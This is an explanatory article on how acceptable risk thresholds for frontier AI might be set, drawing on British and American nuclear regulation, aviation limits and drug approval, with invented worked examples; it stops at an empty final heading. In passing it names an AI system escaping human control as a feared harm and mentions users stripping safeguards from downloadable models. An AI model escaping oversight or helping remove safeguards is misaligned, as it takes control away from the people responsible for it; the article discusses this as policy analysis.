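# Acceptable risk thresholds for frontier AI and the lessons of nuclear regulation

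## What it means to set an acceptable level of risk

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before the people running an activity must stop it or make it safer. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and ships have used such limits for decades. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, began publishing their own in 2023, and governments have since begun to ask for them. These limits concern large harms, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological weapons, or an AI system that escapes human control. A company that releases a powerful model puts people at risk who never agreed to it. Setting any threshold therefore requires deciding how much risk is acceptable and who gets to make that decision.

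### Likelihood and severity

In safety work, risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use this definition in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, taking it from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. People use the word more loosely in everyday speech. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), a public account by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of how it regulates reactors, gives the example of a spectator who says "that's risky" as a steeplechaser approaches a high fence. The spectator usually means that a fall would be nasty, and has no particular probability in mind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the general management standard ISO 31000 is broader still, counting any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives,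 good or bad, as risk. The safety definition suits thresholds better because it keeps benefits out of the measurement, leaving them to be considered afterwards, when someone decides how much of the measured risk is worth taking.

An invented example shows why both halves matter. Plant A has, on average, one accident a year, and each accident kills one person. Plant B has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people. Multiply likelihood by severity and the two plants come out the same:

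- Plant A: 1 accident per year × 1 death = 1 expected death per year
- Plant B: 1/100,000 accidents per year × 100,000 deaths = 1 expected death per year

Over 40 years, Plant A would kill about 40 people. Plant B would almost certainly kill nobody, since the chance of even one accident in that time is about 1 in 2,500. But an accident at Plant B would destroy a city, and the plant's safety record would look perfect until then.

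Most people don't regard these plants as equally acceptable. HSE observed that society takes one event with many deaths more seriously than the same number of deaths one at a time, partly because a large accident also brings disruption, abandoned land and a crisis of public accountability. A limit on expected deaths alone doesn't reflect that preference, so regulators who limit fatalities usually set a maximum frequency for each of several death tolls, with lower frequencies for higher tolls. Suppose a regulator permits accidents that kill 10,000 or more people no more often than once in a million years. Plant A would meet that limit, but Plant B would exceed it by a factor of ten.

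### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Limits on AI come in three main kinds, which differ in what they measure.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations. This number is easy to check early, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that better algorithms can put harmful abilities into smaller models, while some large models have only benign ones. Koessler and her co-authors would use compute only as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely.

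A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model requires specified safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, has a "High" level for cyber risk, which a model reaches if, among other things, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Under most company policies, if testers find an ability that meets a threshold, the company must apply the corresponding safeguards, a pattern the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments".

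A risk threshold limits the harm itself. Koessler and her co-authors offer a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Actual rules often specify only one of these two quantities. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in damage, but they put no number on the likelihood.

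The gap between capability and risk is easiest to see in the arithmetic that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use for misuse. For each route to harm they write

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from one success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. A more capable model raises P, and perhaps N by drawing in people who could not have tried before. But N also depends on how many people want to do harm and can get hold of the model, and h on how well everyone else has prepared. So two releases of one model can carry different risks. Anterola and colleagues scale the result by a factor for the manner of release, set at 1 for a public online service, lower for access limited to vetted users, and possibly above 1 when anyone can download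 the model and strip out its safeguards.

Some thresholds fall between these kinds. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which describes outcomes but gives no number. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level and still not trigger Google DeepMind's threshold. The terminology can also be confusing. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, used "risk thresholds" for what were capability thresholds on the definitions above.

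### Unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable

A single line between "safe" and "unsafe" is rarely enough. The British approach to nuclear safety uses two lines, which divide risks into three bands. It grew out of a 1986 recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public could respond. Until then, HSE recalled, people had tended to treat the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts.

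HSE's answer separated two words that most people use interchangeably. To *tolerate* a risk is to live with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly, and to go on reducing it where possible. To *accept* a risk is to take it "pretty well as it is". The bands follow from this:

- Above the upper line a risk is unacceptable, and no ordinary benefit can justify it.
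- Between the lines it is tolerable, provided the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (the duty known as ALARP).
- Below the lower line it is broadly acceptable, and the regulator need not ask for more.

According to Koessler and colleagues, the upper line for a member of the public near a British nuclear plant is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per plant-year, and the lower line is 1 in a million. The lower line is comparable to the general risk of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home, which HSE put at about 1 in a million a year. In guidance updated in June 2025, HSE stated that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

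None of the bands is at zero risk. HSE told its readers that there is no such thing as "nil risk", and that a person who avoids one risk by doing something else takes on others. Koessler and her co-authors write that a company deciding whether to release an AI model also necessarily accepts some level of risk. In their example, a company accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. Few companies would publish such a statement, but omitting it doesn't change the probability. A company that releases a model just below its capability threshold accepts whatever risk that model carries. If the model is above the threshold and has safeguards, the company accepts the residual risk that remains with those safeguards in place. A company that doesn't state how much risk it accepts has still set a limit, but outsiders can't examine it.

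Whoever sets an acceptable level of risk must also have the standing to do so. HSE wrote that final judgements about tolerability belong to the people who bear the risk and not to experts alone. Koessler et al. take a similar view of AI, arguing that companies should experiment with risk thresholds now but that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define them.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

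On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States; Mistral AI from France; Samsung and Naver from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China.

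In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), preserved by the policy archive AGORA, each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would explain how the company will identify, assess and limit severe risks. It would also set thresholds at which those risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. Companies would continue developing and deploying a model only if they judged that the residual risk stayed below the thresholds. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy it at all.

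The commitments were voluntary, and a company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people would use the model, or other factors. Companies did not have to state a probability. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody had published a single authoritative set by January 2026.

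Only some companies kept the simplest promise, which was to publish a safety framework. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of them as having published no framework by November 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list kept by the evaluation organisation METR, also shows eight companies falling short. Six had no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai, while IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. Anterola and colleagues judged in July 2026 that companies had produced the published thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

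### Two ways for a limit to go wrong

A risk limit can allow an activity that does more harm than good, or block one that does more good than harm. The clearest writing on these errors is about medicines, where a regulator must approve or reject each product.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, consider a drug that raises a patient's chance of living by *i* and, through side effects, lowers it by *r*. A regulator who wanted only to keep the most people alive would approve it whenever *i* is larger than *r*. One who regards a death caused by the drug as 1.5 times as bad as a death from going without it would accept a 10% risk of killing the patient only for at least a 15% chance of saving them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue for weighting the two kinds of death equally, and think that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is far from doing so. In their simplified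 picture, the agency sets a maximum *r* and a minimum *i* separately, and so rejects a drug whose side effects are slightly over the maximum, however many lives it would save. Doctors were reluctant to offer Zeckhauser's own wife a bone marrow transplant with a 4% chance of killing her, even though the best guess at the gain in survival was 10%. She had the transplant and recovered.

The usual explanation for why a regulator would lean toward refusal is that only mistaken approvals have visible victims. If an approved drug kills a child, the parents know what happened, reporters interview them and legislators hold hearings. But parents whose child dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured may never learn that the drug exists. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a website critical of the agency, adds that bad approvals tend to be reversed, because injuries lead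 to complaints and withdrawal, while bad refusals give no one a reason to investigate. It quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official, whose team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when reviews averaged more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because the quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

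That is an advocate's anecdote, but the history of AIDS drugs supports the mechanism. The people harmed by refusals were organised and loud, and the FDA announced a faster process two weeks after their October 1988 protest at the agency. The lean towards caution can also change over time. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that typical review times roughly halved between 1993 and 2003.

The asymmetry also depends on the kind of harm. A mistake in permitting Plant A becomes obvious within a few years, but a mistake in permitting Plant B stays as hidden as a wrongful refusal, possibly for centuries. By the time an accident reveals it, it is too late to correct. A frontier model probably resembles Plant A for some dangers and Plant B for others, and much of the disagreement about AI limits is over which plant is the right comparison for a given danger.

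### Why nuclear power, and five views on the line

People who discuss limits on AI compare it to nuclear technology more than to anything else. According to an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is common partly because of the nuclear industry's methods for assessing risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces quantified risk assessment to the nuclear and aerospace industries, particularly to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them into an overall estimate.

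The nuclear industry's history is also relevant. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents nuclear power as a promising technology derailed by public backlash after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Others blame the rules more than the accidents for the industry's decline. Either way, nuclear power offers decades of evidence about written limits, what they cost and what people used instead.

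Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues stress that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system working in open-ended settings, which weakens the comparison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the analogy as a basis for policy on the similar grounds that AI is general-purpose in a way nuclear technology is not.

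There are five main views on where the line should go:

- Fix a numerical limit in advance, stating how probable a harm of a given size may be, and hold every developer to it.
- Require developers to keep reducing risk, even below the legal limit, for as long as the reductions are reasonable, which is the duty that nuclear regulators call ALARA or ALARP.
- Give safety duties a definite stopping point, because open-ended ones keep tightening until they block technologies safer than those in use.
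- Judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a world that already contains other models and other means of doing harm.
- Treat irreversible catastrophe as a case apart, with a tolerance close to zero whatever the expected benefits, much as treaties ban biological weapons outright instead of managing their use.

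## Fixing a numerical limit in advance

The case for a numerical limit rests largely on setting it before a model is assessed. A company that has spent months and a great deal of money on a model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable. If nobody wrote down beforehand what "acceptable" meant, the company can adjust the standard to fit the model. Koessler and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think that a limit fixed in advance would help prevent it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, worry that without a stated limit, risk can grow over time because each model can be a little riskier than the last, and safeguards can fall further behind, without anyone deciding to accept more risk.

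A numerical limit also puts different dangers on one scale. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may tolerate far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Koessler and her co-authors concede that risk estimates alone would reveal the mismatch, but an estimate without a limit doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A limit on harm also leaves the choice of safeguards open. A regulator doesn't have to prescribe particular measures for a technology that changes every few months, and companies can look for cheaper or better ones.

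### The limits in aviation and nuclear power

In 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued guidance that a failure severe enough to stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Campos and colleagues convert this to one catastrophe in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single plane. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could have one such failure every 20 years and still meet the limit.

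In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted two safety goals that compare the risk from a reactor with the risks people already face. For people living near a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other kinds of accident. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

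About 2 in every 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so a plant may add about 2 deaths per million people a year. In a town of 10,000, other causes would produce about 20 cancer deaths a year, and a plant exactly at the limit would add one every 50 years. Nobody could detect that increase by counting deaths, so checking a plant against the goal requires calculation.

The NRC never made the goals a regulation. Its staff used them to help judge which new requirements to propose and whether to impose those requirements on plants already running. A plant could comply with every rule that applied to it without proving that it met the 0.1% goals.

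### From a tolerable risk to a capability test

Koessler and her co-authors propose a similar arrangement for AI. First, somebody sets a limit on how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. They use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it. Everyday decisions then rest mainly on these capability thresholds, because testers can measure what a system can do more reliably than anyone can estimate the harm it will cause.

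Here is how this might work for a mass-casualty attack. All the numbers in the example are invented.

First, a government decides that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills over 1,000 people.

**2. The chain of steps.** Analysts believe that ten groups a year seriously attempt such an attack and that each must get through four steps.

| Step | Chance of success without the model | Chance with a model exactly at the limit |
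|---|---|---|
| Plan the attack | 20% | 30% |
| Obtain the materials | 10% | 10% |
| Produce the weapon | 1% | 1.33% |
| Use it before anyone intervenes | 5% | 5% |
| All four steps | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Ten attempts a year | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 |

**3. Finding the uplift that would breach the limit.** Without the model, the yearly probability is 1 in 10,000. The limit allows another 1 in 10,000, so a model breaches it if it more than doubles an attacker's overall chance of success. Suppose this model raises the chance of successful planning from 20% to 30%, a factor of 1.5. That leaves a factor of 2 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 for the other steps. If production is the only other step it helps with, it can raise the chance of success there from 1% to at most 1.33% without breaching the limit.

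**4. Turn the uplift into a test.** Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. 15% of beginners succeed at it with only the internet. Experts judge that success at the real step would rise in proportion to success at the harmless one. The capability threshold is therefore 15% × 1.33 = 20%. If more than 20% of beginners succeed with the model's help, the company must add safeguards before release.

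Now suppose that 51 of 300 volunteers succeed, which is 17%. Whether the model passes depends on how evaluators account for chance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes two options, which are to compare the threshold with either the average or the upper end of the confidence interval. The 95% interval here runs from about 13% to 21%, so the model passes if evaluators use the average but fails if they use the upper end. Raman and colleagues would treat such an overlap with the threshold as a reason to run a larger study. With 1,200 volunteers and the same success rate, the interval would shrink to about 15% to 19%, and the model would pass either way.

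The 20% threshold is less precise than it looks, because it depends on guesses made several steps earlier. If the model leads five more groups to try, there are 15 attempts a year instead of ten, and the help with planning alone breaches the limit. The threshold also depends on the period over which harm is counted. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months, to match the business year, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, and so fall outside that period.

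The number of activities that share a limit also matters. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. When the FAA merged them in 2016, it set the combined limit at 100 in a million, roughly the sum of the three. The hypothetical limit above applies to one model, so ten companies that each used their full allowance would together add a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

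### Objections to the proposal

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Koessler and her co-authors accept this, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. A company could even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimates or the capability brought large benefits.

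This is a reasonable response to poor estimates, but it defeats much of the purpose of fixing a limit in advance, because a company with strong reasons to find its model acceptable has equally strong reasons to dismiss an unwelcome estimate as unreliable.

A strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. One remedy is to have different people estimate each step in the chain of events leading to harm, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. Regulators could also check the companies' estimates or make their own.

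Others object that a general-purpose technology has too many effects for developers to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already deal with this problem when they decide which consequences a person is liable for. A threshold could, for example, cover harm to users and harm by malicious actors, but not job losses caused by AI.

Setting a numerical limit on risk can also make thresholds less strict. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies have mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm rather than how likely it is to do so, which can make thresholds too strict. If no group could obtain the materials in the example, help with planning would not add to the risk.

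Raman and colleagues make the same observation but draw the opposite conclusion. They agree that a beginner's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the chance of using it were close to zero. Since reliable estimates of that chance don't exist, they would set the threshold as though the knowledge were dangerous. While the estimates remain poor, Koessler and colleagues would make rough ones and give them limited weight, whereas Raman and colleagues would rely more on a wide margin of safety.

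### Paired indicators, tiers and margins

Campos and colleagues include safeguards in the calculation. They would translate a tolerable level of risk into pairs of measurements. A "key risk indicator" is a proxy for the danger, usually a test of the model's abilities, and a "key control indicator" measures how well the safeguards work. If a model reaches a given level on the first, its safeguards must reach a given level on the second.

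In the invented example, suppose a later model doubles the chance of producing the weapon, so that 30% of beginners succeed at the laboratory task, and still multiplies the chance of successful planning by 1.5. An attacker's overall chance of success triples, and the model adds a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year, twice the limit. Safeguards that kept half of the groups from getting any help would bring the added risk back to 1 in 10,000. The pair would therefore require safeguards that deny help to at least half of attackers if 30% of beginners succeed. Any two of the tolerable risk, the level of ability and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. A developer that can't reach the required level of control must stop development until it can.

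Campos and colleagues give a fictional example about hacking, in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, would require a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They also describe the total tolerable risk as a budget that a developer can divide among abilities. A company that wanted its model to be better at programming could allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks.

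*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes sorting AI systems into several tiers by expected harm, with safeguards attached to each. It recommends that developers define the tiers with numbers where the evidence allows, with descriptions of harmful scenarios where it doesn't, and by capabilities alone only as a last resort. A safety buffer would place borderline systems in the higher tier, and the buffer would be wider where measurement is poor and where the tier is more dangerous.

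Raman and colleagues propose "good, not perfect" thresholds with the margin built in. They would set them where a model makes a "substantial" difference, before the difference becomes "severe". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold when it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, because users can remove the safeguards.

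However, they don't want to set the limit at the smallest detectable effect, because a company whose sensitive tests found, say, a 10% gain in accuracy would then be worse off than one that hadn't looked closely.

Companies have been slow to set numerical risk limits in advance. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that rules for accepting risk from frontier AI were still mostly capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats each such threshold in one company's framework as an "implicit risk tolerance".

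### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its rules on acceptable risk are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in English in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute. These rules apply only to models with "systemic risk", and the lead drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

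A company that signs must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though it may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached. It may add risk estimates to these definitions. It must also justify how the tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

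The company must then leave a safety margin when it compares a model with its criteria. The margin has to allow for abilities that the tests missed, improvements to the model after the assessment, and users getting around safeguards. In the invented example, a company might treat 18% as the boundary instead of 20%. If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must not proceed. It must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again. Before release, it sends the EU's AI Office a detailed justification that includes the size of the margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

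The Code doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose the level themselves, but that choosing it beforehand stops them from adjusting it when they decide whether to release a model. This may be weak protection, because a company doesn't have to confirm its framework until two weeks before a model goes on the market, and it can update the framework later if it records what changed and why. The Code makes it harder to change the standard quietly, but a company that starts with a high tolerance for risk can keep it for as long as the AI Office finds its justification adequate.

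### Many small accidents or one large one

Whoever writes the limit must also decide how it should treat very large accidents. Campos and colleagues prefer to express tolerable risk as probability multiplied by severity. On that measure, the hypothetical Plants A and B, one with frequent small accidents and the other with a rare enormous one, are equally acceptable. The NRC's 0.1% goals don't reflect the size of an accident, because they are proportions and stay the same whether a plant is near a village or a city.

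The Dutch nuclear regulator's limit on the probability of an accident falls faster than the number of deaths rises. Koessler and colleagues give the limit as a yearly probability of (1 in 100,000) ÷ N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people. The table compares this with a limit that is inversely proportional to the number of deaths.

| Deaths in one accident | Proportional limit (per year) | Dutch limit (per year) | Expected deaths a year at the Dutch limit |
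|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

The expected number of deaths is the same in every row under the proportional limit, but under the Dutch limit it falls by a factor of ten each time the accident becomes ten times larger.

One argument for the steeper rule is the wider disruption that HSE saw in large accidents. Koessler and colleagues also think it prudent to leave a larger margin of safety where harm is more consequential and irreversible. The argument against the steeper rule is that each victim loses the same thing however many others die. A society that spends more to prevent a death in a large accident than a death in a small one will save fewer lives with the same money.

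Neither rule extends easily to the harms people fear most from AI. For an event that kills 10 million people, the proportional limit would be 1 in 100 billion a year, and the Dutch formula would give 1 in 100 quadrillion. Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model that finely, so a regulator bound by either limit would have to forbid the model or ignore the limit.

### Who chooses the number

Estimating a risk is a different task from deciding how much risk to tolerate. Estimating it takes expertise, which for AI is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might want to carry out an attack.

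In aviation, the FAA sets the risk threshold, not the manufacturers. Campos and colleagues think AI regulators should do the same, through a democratic process. Caputo and colleagues add that competition pressures companies to cut corners, and that this pressure will be worst for the most capable models, which are also the most dangerous. In a survey of AI experts that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds.

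Regulators have no settled method for choosing a limit, however. Koessler and colleagues found three in use: copying other industries, weighing costs against benefits, and looking at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. Most regulators seem to have copied other industries, which may be why so many of them cap an individual's risk of death at 1 in a million per year.

Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the annual frequency they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators did one by calculating how much benefit aviation produces per death and applying the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which for AI would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

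A numerical limit also raises the question of which country's regulator should set it. People near a British reactor can vote for the government that oversees it, but a model offered worldwide may harm people anywhere. Raman and colleagues point out that damage a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic for a poor one. An American regulator would therefore be setting the acceptable risk for many people who had no say in it.

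Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want each company to publish its own limit, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from what other industries allow. The invented limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would need a lot of justification. British authorities treat that frequency as unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people in the transport of dangerous substances, and the Swiss limit for accidents that kill as many people in tunnels and fixed installations is 100,000 times stricter.

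## Reducing risk as far as is reasonable: ALARA and ALARP

Supporters of ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") and ALARP, its British counterpart, think a company should have to keep reducing risk below the legal limit as far as is reasonable. Suppose a model adds slightly less risk than the law allows, and a cheap filter would halve that risk. A developer bound only by the limit could leave the filter out, but supporters of ALARA and ALARP think the developer should have to install it.

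A single limit for a whole industry has to be loose enough for most operators to meet, so many of them could do better at little cost. A duty to keep reducing risk requires them to make those improvements without a new rule for each one. It also gives some protection if the regulator set the limit too high.

### From a coal mine to the three bands

The meaning of the British duty comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The law required mine owners to make underground roads secure unless that wasn't reasonably practicable. Part of a road collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, and his widow sued. The Board pointed to the cost of supporting every road in its mines.

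Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". An owner could refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it required were in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert. The owner had to assess this before any accident, and had to prove the disproportion if the case came to court. The Board failed to prove it and lost.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the idea to nearly all workplaces. Employers must protect their workers, and members of the public whom their work affects, "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable.

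HSE later placed this duty between its two lines, which for the public are annual chances of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. In a town of 10,000 people, the upper line would mean one death a year and the lower line one a century. The upper line for workers is higher, at 1 in 1,000, partly because they accept the risk in return for a wage. The lower line is policy rather than law, so the 1974 Act still applies below it, but HSE doesn't usually press for further reductions there.

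HSE has no fixed formula for gross disproportion. Its guidance starts from the factors it gave to the Sizewell inquiry, under which an operator should spend up to about 3 times the value of the benefit to protect workers, about 2 times to protect the public from low risks, and about 10 times to protect the public from high risks. The test therefore deliberately favours safety, and does so more strongly as risks approach the upper limit of what is tolerable.

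### The American rule and the linear model

American nuclear regulation has a similar duty without the tilt. 10 CFR 20.1101(b), reproduced in eCFR's *Radiation protection programs*, requires anyone licensed to handle radioactive material to use procedures and engineering controls, "to the extent practical", to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable (ALARA). The definition requires licensees to consider the state of technology, the cost of improvements relative to their benefits, and the public interest in using nuclear energy. ALARA applies below fixed annual limits of 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for members of the public. A rem is a unit of radiation dose adjusted for biological harm, and a chest X-ray gives about 0.01 rem.

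The usual reason for reducing doses that are already legal is the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates 5.8 fatal cancers for every 10,000 rem of combined dose, however it is divided among people. By this estimate, a year at the public limit adds a fatal cancer risk of about 1 in 17,000, and a year at the workers' limit about 1 in 345.

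The second figure is well above HSE's ceiling for workers. When the NRC last overhauled its radiation rules, in 1991, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, was moving to an average limit of 2 rem a year for workers. The NRC kept its limit at 5 rem. American workers therefore depend more on ALARA, or on their employers' own caution, to keep their doses within the limits that other countries enforce.

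Nobody can verify the linear model directly at low doses. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, cancer risk is proportional to dose down to about 10 rem, but below that, chance variation and small biases obscure any effect. If 100,000 people each received 1 rem, the model would predict 58 extra deaths. About 20,000 of them would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily move that total by more than 100 in either direction.

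*A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that two larger studies, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study, have so far found a linear association between cumulative dose and some kinds of cancer, even at low doses. Critics of the linear model reply that cells can repair damaged DNA, so a small dose spread over years may do less harm than the model implies, or none. The NRC accepts that such repair happens, but cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 1 rem. If that is correct, the 5-rem limit for workers isn't a safe dose, whether or not a threshold exists.

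### Whether to buy a filter

Cost-benefit analysis under ALARA needs a price for radiation dose. The NRC's general figure is $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars. A person-rem is a unit of collective dose, equal to 1 rem received by one person or 0.001 rem received by each of 1,000 people. In its 2022 reassessment of the figure, the NRC multiplied the risk of a fatal cancer by the "value of a statistical life", which is what society would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death averted:

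$9.0 million × 0.00058 = $5,220, rounded to $5,200

Suppose a filter costs $900,000 to install at a reactor with 100,000 people living nearby. It would cut their collective dose by 5 person-rem a year for 20 years, or 100 person-rem in total. Each resident would avoid 0.001 rem over the whole period, a tenth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Under the linear model, the filter would avert 100 × 0.00058 = 0.058 deaths, or about a 1 in 17 chance of saving one life. At $5,200 per person-rem, the avoided dose is worth $520,000.

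| Test | Most the operator must spend | Is the filter required? |
|---|---|---|
| $5,200 per person-rem, simple balance | $520,000 | No |
| The same value, with a disproportion factor of 2 | $1.04 million | Yes |
| The same value, with a disproportion factor of 10 | $5.2 million | Yes |
| $1,000 per person-rem, simple balance | $100,000 | No |

The filter costs 1.7 times as much as its benefits are worth. That is enough to reject it on a simple cost-benefit test, but a British operator who used the same price would struggle to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

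The last row is the one that legally applies to American reactor waste systems. At a hearing in 1974, regulators considered studies that valued a person-rem at between $10 and $980. They found no consensus, and in 1975 they adopted $1,000 as an "interim measure". In 2023 the NRC drafted a replacement, *Cost-Benefit Analysis for Power Reactor Radwaste Systems*, which would have raised the figure to $5,200 and adjusted it every year. An unofficial copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile still had the old wording in August 2026. Prices have risen several-fold since 1975, so this part of the duty has weakened in real terms, although people often say that ALARA only gets stricter.

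Other assumptions matter as much as the price. Most of the filter's benefits come years after the operator pays for it. Discounting them at 7% a year, a rate the NRC uses, cuts their value from $520,000 to about $275,000, and the filter would then fail the cost-benefit test even with a disproportion factor of 3. If radiation is harmless below some threshold dose, and the residents' doses are below it, the filter saves nobody.

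### The move to abandon ALARA

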